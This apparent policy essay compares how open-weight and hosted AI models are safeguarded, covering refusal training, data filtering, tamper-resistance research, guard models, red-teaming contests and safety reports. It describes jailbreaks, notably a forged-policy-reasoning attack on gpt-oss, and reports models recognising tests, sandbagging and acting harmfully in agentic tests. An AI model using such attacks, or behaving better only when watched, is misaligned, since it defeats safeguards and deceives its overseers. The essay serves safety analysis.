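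For an open model, the bigger problem is that the red team considered only attackers who don't retrain the model. It imagined a typical chatbot user who asks directly, and a more capable one who disguises requests, copies published jailbreaks or escalates gradually over a conversation. The 75% figure therefore does not apply to retrained copies of Phi-3.

Microsoft continued the work with Phi-3.5 in August 2024. Fluent speakers tested the larger of the two new models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. In all four languages, it usually refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted common jailbreaks, but role-playing over several turns led it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech. Haider and colleagues report this weakness without describing a fix.

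### Comparing Phi with Microsoft's closed models

Haider and colleagues list 31 contributors, 17 of them from the red team. That is a lot of people for a family of models that anyone can use for free, even if some worked on it only briefly. But the paper covers only Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, so it isn't evidence of how Microsoft treated Phi-4 or Phi's successor, Aion Instruct.

The paper doesn't show whether Microsoft does more for open or closed models either. The red team gave Phi-3, Gemma, Mixtral and Llama 3 the same tests but didn't include a closed Microsoft model, and the current MAI models came later. At its 2026 developer conference, Microsoft AI promised protection against voice cloning and fewer over-refusals for MAI. Neither promise can be compared with a measured drop in harmful answers from a text model two years earlier.

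The two accounts overlap on over-refusals. Phi-3's rate of false refusals would annoy paying customers, who can switch to a competitor, so Microsoft has a commercial reason to reduce it in a hosted product. Someone using the open model can instead retrain it if it refuses too often. To protect revenue, a company may therefore train its closed models to refuse more precisely, which is harder than training them to refuse more often.

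Microsoft could make the comparison with fairly little effort because its red team already has PyRIT, a free software tool that automates attacks and scores the answers. It could run the same prompts against a current Phi model, Aion Instruct and an MAI model, with all server-side filters off. This would show which weights Microsoft had trained more carefully. Ideally, the published results would include false refusals and how many rounds of repair each model went through.

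In 2024, the safety of Microsoft's open models still depended partly on GPT-4, a closed model. GPT-4 rewrote training answers, played the attacker in simulated conversations and graded the results.

### The extra training in Muse Spark Open

Meta said that it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training specifically because the weights are open, and in that respect it went further than Microsoft. According to PyTorch's article on the release, written by a team at Meta, the purpose was to make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails".

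That is a demanding goal. If a model refuses 80% of dangerous requests and a server filter cuts the share of dangerous requests that succeed from 20% to 2%, the model would have to refuse 98% to get the same result without the filter. A 75% reduction in harmful answers, as in Phi-3, would bring the success rate down to 5%, still two and a half times the hosted rate. Meta would also have to avoid making the model refuse too many harmless requests.

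Meta had a chance to learn from real use before the open release, because it offered version 1.2 as a hosted model in August and published the weights in October. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of staged release because a developer can watch for unexpected uses and adjust its safeguards before it loses control of the model. Two months of real attempts at misuse would be very useful for a break-fix cycle, but Meta hasn't described using them that way.

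Meta's published description of the results has little detail. In the October announcement, Meta wrote that they "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and referred readers to the model card for details. It had used almost the same sentence in April about the closed Muse Spark. It is unclear from this wording whether the extra training made the open model safer than the hosted one, or only brought it closer to what the hosted one achieves with its filters. The announcement also omits the amount of training, the rate of false refusals, and results for a copy that staff had retrained.

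According to PyTorch's article, Muse Spark Open shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had kept closed. A base model is the result of pretraining, before the company trains it how to behave. The two models therefore learned from the same pretraining text, and any filtering of dangerous material, which Meta listed among its protections in its April account of Muse Spark, applied to both. The safety work Meta did for the open model alone came later, in post-training.

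Post-training can suppress what a model learned earlier, but the knowledge usually stays in the weights. Muse Spark contained substantial knowledge. The April finding was that the model was likely "high risk" in chemistry and biology without safeguards, and Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* reached a similar conclusion about a version in which several agents work on a problem together. Meta again relied on safeguards to lower the rating. Anyone who has the open weights can build a similar multi-agent system without the safeguards.

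The extra training probably reduces misuse by people who run the model unmodified. It would constrain a determined user only if it survived retraining, and Meta released tools for retraining the model on the same day as the model itself.

### Removing dangerous material before training

Undoing refusal training takes few examples because it only reverses a learned behavior. If the model never learned the harmful material, an attacker has to teach it, which takes much more data.

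In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They used the full collection of text for some models and a filtered version for the others.

The filter started with a list of suspicious terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder one used a small classifier to check flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those that seemed harmless.

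The researchers measured the effect with questions from WMDP-Bio, a test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the test right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their performance on subjects unrelated to biology did not measurably decline.

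The researchers then attacked the models by training them on about 300 million tokens of text like the text they had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) of this training, while methods applied after pretraining typically fail within several hundred. One of the strongest of these methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, so an owner could remove the protection by accident. The same retraining did not restore the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models.

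Filtering was also cheap. It took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost $6,000 to $12,000 at the cloud prices Mowshowitz used for gpt-oss. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power for training. The share should be smaller for a larger model, because the computing power needed for filtering grows with the amount of text, while that needed for training grows with the amount of text times the number of active parameters. With 42 billion active parameters, as in Muse Spark Open, the same filter would take about 0.14%.

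The attack took even less compute, about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the data to be the main obstacle. Creating the WMDP questions and documents reportedly cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect.

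Filtering has important limits:

- **Supplied information.** The filtered models could answer questions about biology when a passage containing the answer was in front of them, as it would be with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but nothing the researchers tried withstood retraining and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage may not need the model much.
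- **Harmful tendencies.** Filtering out toxic text does little to stop a model from being toxic or complying with harmful requests. In some experiments it made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to recognise such content to avoid it.
- **Scale.** The models were small, handled only text and had no training as chatbots. The questions tested facts and couldn't show whether a model could guide someone through an experiment.

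A model trained on data filtered to remove dangerous biology can still use that information if it is connected to a database containing it. For a company with both open and closed models, this limit of filtering is partly an advantage for the closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dangerous biology out of a hosted model's weights and let vetted scientists use the model with a separate database of that material. The company can't vet the people who download an open model, and they can connect it to any database they like.

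### Filtering in the companies' own models

Results from a real release are less encouraging. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's study of gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective. The model scored high on biorisk tests without its refusals, which fits that reading. A lot of relevant knowledge may have got past the filter that OpenAI reused from GPT-4o, or the model may have worked it out from other material.

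The breadth of the filter may explain the difference. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed about one document in twelve, including many harmless ones. Casper and colleagues reviewed research on filtering and found that its effects seem to last when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it covers a niche topic. A model may be able to infer a missing niche topic from related material in its training data. But OpenAI hasn't published how much it removed, so outsiders can't test this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues also complained that several leading developers, including OpenAI and Meta, mentioned filtering without giving precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

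The WMDP biology scores on the Muse Glimmer card, which Unsloth reproduces, are an indirect check on data filtering. The largest Gemma 4, Glimmer and the closed Muse Spark all scored above 85%, where random guessing gives 25%. Whatever filtering Google and Meta did, it clearly didn't remove the biology knowledge that WMDP tests from these models, open or closed. The companies may have kept that knowledge on purpose, because much of it is useful to doctors and biologists, and removed only more dangerous text. Even so, these models have not had the kind of broad filtering that worked in *Deep Ignorance*.

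The likely reason is that broad filtering makes a model less capable. A company can easily afford the chip-hours for filtering, but if its open and closed models share a base model, as Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark 1.3 do, the paid product loses the filtered knowledge too. Avoiding that would mean pretraining a second model of 816 billion parameters, at enormous expense. This gave Meta a strong incentive to put its open-only safety work into post-training, where it is cheapest to add and easiest to remove.

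Google can't use this excuse for Gemma 4, and OpenAI can't use it for gpt-oss, because both models were trained separately from the start. A broad biology filter would have added little to the cost of training them and would not have affected Gemini or OpenAI's hosted models. The main drawback would have been a model that knows less biology than its competitors. Google hasn't described removing dangerous science from Gemma's training data.

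Hacking is a harder case for data filtering, and it matters more for a model like Muse Spark Open, which Meta built for programming. The skills for attacking software overlap closely with those for defending it, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate them. They also warn that a developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

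### Training a model to resist tampering

After pretraining, a developer can also try to make the model's safeguards harder to remove. One method, TAR, repeatedly retrains the model as an attacker might, measures how much harmful behaviour returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack restores less of it.

Defences against hostile retraining have proved weaker than their developers claimed. Casper and colleagues found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. When other researchers attacked the best of these defences, they lasted several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR, one such defence, out of their experiments partly because earlier tests had found it weak against retraining and had shown that it made models write less fluently.

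In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, including five copies of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened. For each combination of model and attack, they ran 40 trials to find the most effective settings, as a patient attacker would. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how willingly, specifically and convincingly the model responded. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

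All 21 models failed, including the hardened copies, with the worst attack bringing each to a score above 0.74. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) adds to this evidence, and its title states its conclusion.

Hossain and colleagues measured whether a model would answer, but a model can answer confidently and still be wrong. Their result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the protection came from the model's lack of knowledge. Most of the models they tested were small, though they also tested models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters.

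Hossain and colleagues compared models before and after ordinary post-training and found that its effect on tamper resistance went in opposite directions in Llama 3 and Qwen3. This weakens the hope that more safety post-training makes Muse Spark Open harder to tamper with. Meta's extra training could have increased the model's tamper resistance, left it unchanged or slightly reduced it, and only a test on a retrained copy would show which.

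Providers also have more ways to protect a hosted model when customers fine-tune it. Because the provider controls the fine-tuning, it can screen customers' data, add safety examples to the training, or repair the model afterwards. Microsoft and its partners could do this for the MAI models that customers tune through Fireworks and Baseten. A downloaded copy of Phi has only the protection that Microsoft built in before release.

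### What the four companies have used

The table gives the safeguards that each company has described for an open model.

| Open model | Filtering of training data | Safety post-training | Training to resist tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 4 | Child sexual abuse material and some personal information | Yes, for the versions that follow instructions | None known |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material | Yes, using written safety rules | None known |
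| Microsoft's Phi-3 | Not covered in its safety paper | Yes, over several rounds of break-fix | None in its safety paper |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | Shared with a closed model; content undisclosed | Yes, with extra training for use without server filters | None in the release announcement |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents gpt-oss as a sign that techniques for making open models tamper-resistant are starting to be used in released models. That description is generous, because OpenAI used adversarial fine-tuning, the most unusual part of its work, to learn how dangerous an altered model could be, and this did not make the released weights harder to alter.

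It would be unfair to blame the companies for leaving out tamper-resistant training, because independent testers keep breaking it. The method makes a model less fluent and fails after a few hundred fine-tuning steps, so it is a poor use of a safety budget. Data filtering is a better use, since the best public evidence suggests that it works for biology and costs little to run.

### Casual and determined users

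Refusal training protects mainly against casual misuse. An angry teenager who asks an unmodified Phi model for something violent will usually get a refusal, and many people will then give up. Because casual users far outnumber skilled attackers, this may prevent a good deal of everyday harm.

But a casual user doesn't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards if somebody else has already removed them. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Anyone who can download the original can download one of these instead.

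Sharing altered copies also weakens stronger protections. If collecting the data needed to put dangerous biology knowledge back into a filtered model cost $200,000, the expense would deter most individuals. But if one well-funded group did it and 10,000 people downloaded the altered copy, the cost would be $20 per person. Casper and colleagues add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make harmful tampering sufficiently burdensome.

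Data filtering still has an advantage when people share altered copies of a model. Most of those copies have only had their refusals removed, which takes little effort. If the original model's training data was well filtered, such a copy would answer questions about dangerous biology but get most of them wrong. Someone would have to teach it the subject to change that, which takes much more effort.

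## Protections for hosted models, and the filters published for open ones

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep making it safer after launch. It can filter prompts and answers, monitor accounts and ban abusive users, limit sensitive uses to people it has vetted, reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and replace the model with a better version. Once a company publishes a model's weights, most of this work falls to whoever runs a copy.

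Meta has measured part of what such protections achieve. In July 2026 it released Muse Spark 1.1, which replaced the April model in the Meta AI assistant, and also offered it to software developers through an API. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives separate results for the model alone and with its system-level safeguards.

### A harmful request to a hosted model

If someone uses the interface to ask Muse Spark 1.1 for a program that breaks into a company's network, the request arrives through an account, so Meta can connect it with that person's other requests. A classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise harmful text, may block the request. If it doesn't, Muse Spark may still refuse because of its training.

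A company can also check a model's answer before the user sees it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company does this for its hosted models. In subjects such as biology, small, fast classifiers flag text for review, and a slower reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, checks it against detailed rules.

Meta monitors users for long-term misuse, so it can act later if a harmful answer gets through. It keeps the details secret so that attackers can't evade the monitoring, but this also means outsiders can't tell how many accounts Meta suspends or how much staff time the monitoring takes.

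The table shows how often simulated attackers got Muse Spark 1.1 to help with hacking.

| Test (% of attacks that succeeded) | Model alone | With system-level safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Misuse Chat, with ready-made jailbreaks | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Catastrophic Cyber Misuse, with prompts rewritten after each failure | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Poly-Guard, up to ten turns | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| CyberBench, one turn | 3.0 | 0.8 |
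| CyberBench, up to ten turns | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| RedCode, one turn | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| RedCode, up to ten turns | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The safeguards stopped 73% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on single-turn CyberBench, but none on multi-turn RedCode. Without them, attackers would succeed at most about four times as often. That is a real loss of protection, but most of the resistance in these tests came from the model's own training.

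The tests probably understate the advantage of hosting, because they measure whether the system refuses but don't account for long-term monitoring. A real attacker might lose their account before making as many attempts as a simulated one can.

The safeguards also have a cost for customers. With them switched on, Muse Spark 1.1 wrongly refused 11.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions in chat, up from 10.1%, and 9.0% of harmless tasks for an AI agent, up from 4.7%. None of the three rival models refused more than 2.5% of either. (Meta's summary table gives 5.7% for the chat questions, so the exact rate is uncertain.)

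### Repairs before and after launch

The system built around a model can make it less safe. When Meta tested the April version of Muse Spark with its most persistent automated attacker, the attacker succeeded more often against the full Meta AI assistant than against the model alone. Meta traced most of the difference to the standing instructions in the assistant's system message, which made the model more likely to help and so offset some of the benefit of the filters. Meta rewrote the instructions before launch, which lowered the attacker's success rate from 63% to 52%, still above the 44.6% for the model alone.

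Meta also paid for human testing. The outside firm HandshakeAI spent about 149 hours trying to jailbreak early versions. It made 58 attempts against the assistant, and nine produced content that Meta agreed the assistant should have refused. After Meta changed the system, the testers adapted 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, and two of them worked on the new one.

Updates after launch brought larger gains. Meta compared Muse Spark 1.1 with the April model on several of the same tests. The success rate fell from 25.2% to 0.5% for a strong set of jailbreaks, and from 11.9% to 0.7% for instructions hidden in an agent's data. The rate of harmful behaviour on the agentic misalignment test fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. People who used Meta AI got these improvements automatically.

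But the update also made the model more dangerous without its safeguards. Its score on the Cybench hacking exercises rose from 65.4% to 92.9%, and Meta could no longer rule out a "high risk" rating for cybersecurity, in addition to the one for chemistry and biology. It relied on refusals and monitoring to lower both ratings. If Muse Spark Open, the next version, was at least as capable, Meta had to lower both without monitoring.

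Hosting would also let Meta give some users more access than others. In April it wrote that it might let researchers use some of the restricted chemistry and biology abilities through tiered access.

### The same request to an open model

The person who wanted the hacking program can instead download Muse Spark Open, where the only protection is the model's training to refuse such requests. The results for Muse Spark 1.1 on its own roughly indicate how often an unaltered copy of Muse Spark Open would refuse, although Meta gave the open version extra safety training.

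Many people will use the open model through a hosting firm, which puts them somewhere in between.

| Protection | Muse Spark 1.1 from Meta | Muse Spark Open from a hosting firm | Muse Spark Open on a private computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that the provider can suspend | Yes | Yes, at that firm | No |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Meta runs them | Only if the firm or its customer adds them | Only if the user adds them |
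| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, in an unaltered copy | Until the user removes them |
| Monitoring for long-term misuse | Meta does it | Only if the firm does it | No |
| Repairs after launch | Meta replaces the model | The firm has to adopt a new version | The user can keep the old version |

Meta named seven platforms that offer Muse Spark Open to developers. If one of them bans an abusive customer, that customer can try the other six.

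Cisco tested OpenAI's open models without added protection. Single prompts got past gpt-oss-120b 7.2% of the time, while attacks spread over several turns succeeded 61.2% of the time. For the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 14.2% and 79.6%. Cisco sells software that filters AI systems, so it benefits from alarming results, and its attacks were different from Meta's. The percentages therefore don't show that gpt-oss is weaker than Muse Spark. But Meta also found that attacks were more likely to work in longer conversations, and a filter that judges each message separately could easily miss them.

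### Guard models that anyone can run

Several developers publish guard models, which classify prompts or answers as harmful so that a deployer can block them. Meta's Llama Guard labels a conversation safe or unsafe and names the category of harm. Google's ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a text breaks a stated rule, and its original versions have 2 billion, 9 billion or 27 billion parameters. Alibaba offers Qwen3Guard. Microsoft mainly sells filtering as a cloud service, Azure AI Content Safety.

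OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is an open version of the method behind Safety Reasoner. The deployer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reads it with the text to be checked, reasons about how it applies and gives a verdict. A gaming forum, for example, could use it to find posts about cheating. If the forum changed its rules, it would only have to edit the policy, whereas an ordinary classifier would need new examples and more training.

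OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports these results:

| Model | Correct under every policy at once (%) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test (F1, %) | ToxicChat (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
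| gpt-5-thinking (hosted) | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |

F1 combines the share of harmful texts a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If both are 80%, the F1 score is also 80%. The model then misses one in five harmful texts, and one in five of its alarms is false.

The scores in the first column look poor partly because a model has to apply several policies to the same text and get all of them right. With five unrelated policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies the test uses.

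OpenAI's internal tool did better than the published models on that test, but the difference was very small on the other two. Deployers therefore get something close to what OpenAI uses itself. The comparison doesn't include Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, so it can't show which company's guard is the most accurate.

A guard's accuracy also doesn't show how much protection it adds to a particular model. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and a guard catches 90 of the same 100. If the model refuses all ten that the guard misses, nothing gets through, but if it would answer all ten, 10% get through. The title of the 2026 paper *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* suggests that the less favourable case is common.

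### What it costs to run a guard, and who does

The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed. Such a card is a minor expense for a firm that can afford to run Muse Spark Open. But gpt-oss-20b also needs only about 16 gigabytes, so a hobbyist running the filter alongside it would need roughly twice the memory. For the smallest open models, which run on phones, the filter could be larger than the model it protects.

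gpt-oss-safeguard also needs more computing time because it writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In some of its recent launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total computing power to safety reasoning. To limit the computing and the delay, OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide what needs a closer look, and sometimes runs the slower check while the user is already reading the answer. It also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. A deployer who wants protection like OpenAI's has to build a similar arrangement, and perhaps collect the labelled examples too.

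Nobody appears to have published a count of how many deployers turn on a guard. A school or bank has good reason to use one, since a harmful answer could damage its reputation, but someone who downloads a model to get harmful answers does not. Developers could at least include a guard in the standard installation, but Meta didn't name one in its announcement of Muse Spark Open. The developer site that carries Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page still lists Llama Protections, a set of tools named after the older model series.

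When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it wrote that some developers and businesses would have to add their own safeguards to match those around its hosted models. Hosted models also leave some of this work to customers. Meta advises customers of Muse Spark 1.1 to add filters suited to their product and restrict the tools the model can use, but Meta's own filters still run if a customer ignores the advice.

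Meta's trouble with its system message shows why the transfer is risky. Any company that builds on an open model will write instructions telling the model how to be helpful in its own product, and these could weaken the model's refusals. Meta noticed the problem because it had an automated attacker and staff to study the results, both of which a small company adapting Gemma for customer service probably lacks.

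### OpenAI's $500,000 challenge

On the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI launched a public competition to find previously unreported vulnerabilities and harmful behaviours in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. It ran on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. According to Turkmenportal, teams of up to five people had 21 days to enter, and ten winners would receive $50,000 each. Experts from OpenAI and other laboratories were to judge the entries.

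OpenAI's red-teaming challenge drew more than 5,900 participants and more than 600 ranked teams, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from MCML, a German machine-learning research centre. OpenAI's prizes therefore averaged roughly $800 per ranked team, far less than hiring the teams would have cost.

One entry exploited how OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse requests. The model reasons about written safety rules before it answers, so Charles Ye and a teammate added a passage to their request that imitated this reasoning and cited an invented rule. In one version, the rule let users with a lucky coin receive restricted information. The team also examined the model's internal activity and found that the model represented the forged passage much like its own reasoning about policy. Durner, another participant, reports that the finding extended to OpenAI's hosted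 o4-mini.

Other entries covered different weaknesses. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Durner describes his entry, which received an honourable mention and examined whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, including by doing worse on purpose. The team in MCML's notice collected tricks for defeating safeguards based on reasoning. Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing AI systems and won one of the ten prizes, concluded that companies need to test both the model and the whole agent built around it.

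Ye's team posted its write-up and code on Kaggle, and the prize-winning teams presented their results at a closing symposium, according to Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. OpenAI isn't known to have published a combined account of which flaws it confirmed and what it did about them.

OpenAI's red-teaming challenge was a cheap and sensible way to find flaws, but it began after the company had given up control of the weights. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, describes it as one of the ways companies now evaluate models while releasing products rapidly. If OpenAI had given the same teams access three weeks before the release, it could have trained the model against the flaws they found.

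### Whether anyone repairs the open weights

None of the four companies is known to have released revised weights for an open model specifically to fix a safety flaw. They do release new generations, such as Gemma 4 after Gemma 3, and these may be safer. But new generations follow product schedules and could come out many months after someone reports a problem.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is the closest thing to a revised gpt-oss, though the company advises against using it for chat. OpenAI still tested it as a chatbot because nobody can stop people from using it as one. The larger version kept its system message secret 99.3% of the time, up from 83.2% for gpt-oss-120b, but resisted attempts to override the message 72.8% of the time, down from 78.0%. To assess the worst case, OpenAI relied on its earlier study of gpt-oss, reasoning that the results still applied because it had added no biology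 or cybersecurity data when training the new model.

Researchers can easily report a flaw in an open model by posting on its Hugging Face page or publishing a paper. OpenAI also worked with ROOST, an organisation that develops open safety tools, to set up an online community for gpt-oss-safeguard users. Developers haven't committed to acting on the reports, though. Meta invited Muse Spark Open users to share their projects on Hugging Face's forum, but didn't explain in its announcement how to report a safety problem or whether it would release corrected weights.

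### Spending that continues and spending that stops

A developer's safety costs for a hosted model grow with use. If traffic doubles, the filters have to process twice as much, and staff have to respond to new jailbreaks for as long as the model is on sale. The traffic also brings in money. Meta charges $1.25 for each million tokens that customers send to Muse Spark 1.3 and $4.25 for each million it generates.

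Developers do nearly all of their safety spending on an open model before release. Suppose a company spends 25 units on tests and training for an open model and 10 on a hosted one, then 2 a month on monitoring the hosted model. The open model has received more at launch, the totals are equal after seven and a half months, and after two years the hosted model has received more than twice as much. A comparison based on pre-release work, such as OpenAI's fine-tuning study, therefore overstates safety spending on open models relative to hosted ones. Including what deployers spend on their own filters would narrow the gap, but nobody has added up that spending.

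Defenders of open models can reply that outsiders keep working on them after the developer stops, and can do more with weights than with a hosted service. Ye's team could examine the internal activity of gpt-oss, but customers can't examine that of o4-mini. This is a strong argument that openness helps people discover flaws, but a much weaker one that it gets them fixed. The discoveries can also benefit the developer's closed models, since the forged reasoning was found to affect o4-mini too.

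OpenAI isn't known to have confirmed changing any hosted model because of the finding. If it did make such a change, its paying customers are now protected against an attack that still works on the copies of gpt-oss-20b people downloaded in 2025.

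## What the safety documents disclose about each line

Outsiders know about a company's tests and safeguards mostly from what it publishes with each model. Some models get only a model card, while others get a safety report, a longer document that describes dangerous-capability tests, safeguards and the reasons for release. In 2026 Meta published more than 150 pages about the closed Muse Spark and a short card about the open Muse Glimmer. The difference may reflect far more safety work on the closed model, but companies have other reasons to write long reports, and they can run tests that they never publish.

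### Four documents scored on the same items

The table shows scores for Meta's April report on Muse Spark and the model cards of three open models. The Gemma 4 card is Google DeepMind's *gemma-4-31B*, on the download page for the largest size. A document gets two points if it covers an item in enough detail for an outsider to check, one if it covers the item partly or in general terms, and none if it leaves the item out.

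| Item | Muse Spark (closed) | Muse Glimmer (open) | gpt-oss (open) | Gemma 4 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sample sizes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside testers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tests on a copy altered to be more dangerous | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Safeguard tests | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reasons for release | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Known failures | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
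| Published by release day | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 16 | 14 | 6 | 15 | 4 |

A document gets both points for dangerous-capability tests if it gives new results in every danger area that the company's safety framework covers. Meta tested Muse Spark in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, where the tasks included fixing software and reproducing research papers. Glimmer's card gets one point because Meta reported biology and chemistry scores but inferred the other two ratings. Gemma's card gets none because Google DeepMind gives no results for weapons-related biology or hacking, though it lists hate speech, harassment and "dangerous content" among the harms its evaluations cover.

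Muse Spark gets one point on altered copies because Meta tested a "helpful-only" version that had never had safety training. Such a test shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Meta didn't train that version further in dangerous subjects because it assumed users would not have the weights. That is reasonable for a hosted model, so the missing point isn't much of a criticism.

Another scorer might change several of these scores by a point. The equal weighting is also arbitrary, since a fine-tuning test matters much more for an open model than prompt publication does. But small changes would not close the gap between the two high totals and the two low ones.

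The totals don't follow openness or document length. The best-documented model and the two worst-documented ones are all open. The contents list of the gpt-oss card ends at page 31, about a fifth of the length of the Muse Spark report.

Meta is the only company in the table with both an open and a closed model, so the scores can't show whether OpenAI or Google documents its open or its closed models better. The table omits Microsoft because its detailed account of safety work on Phi dates from 2024, two years before the current MAI models. It also omits Muse Spark Open because the proper counterpart to the Muse Spark report would be the full report Meta has promised on the open model.

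### What fills the Muse Spark report

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the model on 8 April 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* noted at launch that the full safety report was still to come. Meta dated it 28 April, 20 days after the launch. The report has 157 numbered pages and a cover, and the table divides them by where each part begins.

| Part of the report | Pages |
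|---|---|
| Summary, governance and methods | 14 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 19 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 |
| Loss of control | 22 |
| Jailbreaks, attacks on agents and false refusals | 23 |
| Model behaviour | 44 |
| Content safety and references | 10 |
| Appendices | 10 |

The three catastrophic risks take up 56 pages, a little over a third of the report. The chapter on behaviour includes tests of honesty and scheming, which bear directly on safety, but 17 of its pages cover topics such as the model's personality, its values and how it describes itself. OpenAI's whole chapter on the dangerous capabilities of gpt-oss takes up 13 pages. Meta's research on personality may turn out to be useful, but it would be odd to count it as more safety work than OpenAI's chapter because it is longer.

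The report's length is useful mainly because it gave Meta room for unflattering results. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. In Meta's own tests, the model wrote that it suspected an evaluation in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. A model that knows it is being watched may behave better than it otherwise would. Meta looked for this effect and found evidence of it in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision. Meta also conceded that a sophisticated enough model could make a whole set of tests look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out.

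Meta also discloses enough about its methods for readers to check some of its conclusions. The appendix lists 171 cases for the agentic misalignment test, on which Muse Spark behaved harmfully 47.7% of the time. If Meta ran each case once, the margin of error is about 7.5 points either way, which is too wide to show that the model's true rate is below 50%, the highest score Meta accepts in its own example.

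Even so, the report has large gaps. Meta checked how well its assistant follows the company's rules on ordinary harmful content, such as material about self-harm and violent crime, but chose not to publish the figures. Google DeepMind left the same kind of figures out of its Gemma documents.

Another gap matters more for the open model that followed. Meta divides chemical and biological risk into three outcomes. The first two concern weapons with known effects, and the third concerns highly skilled groups developing biological weapons with new capabilities. Meta thought Muse Spark might pose similar risks under the third outcome, but put off the full assessment until a future deployment called for it, because people could use the model only through Meta's own products.

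### Glimmer's card and a fairer comparison

Glimmer's card covers catastrophic risk in fewer than 250 words and a table of six biology and chemistry tests. Two of the 24 rows in the card's main results table are also about safety, so Meta reports eight measures of danger or safety for Glimmer. The two summary tables in the Muse Spark report list 47 such measures. By this count, Meta reported about six times as many for Muse Spark, the closed model, which is a much smaller difference than the difference in page counts.

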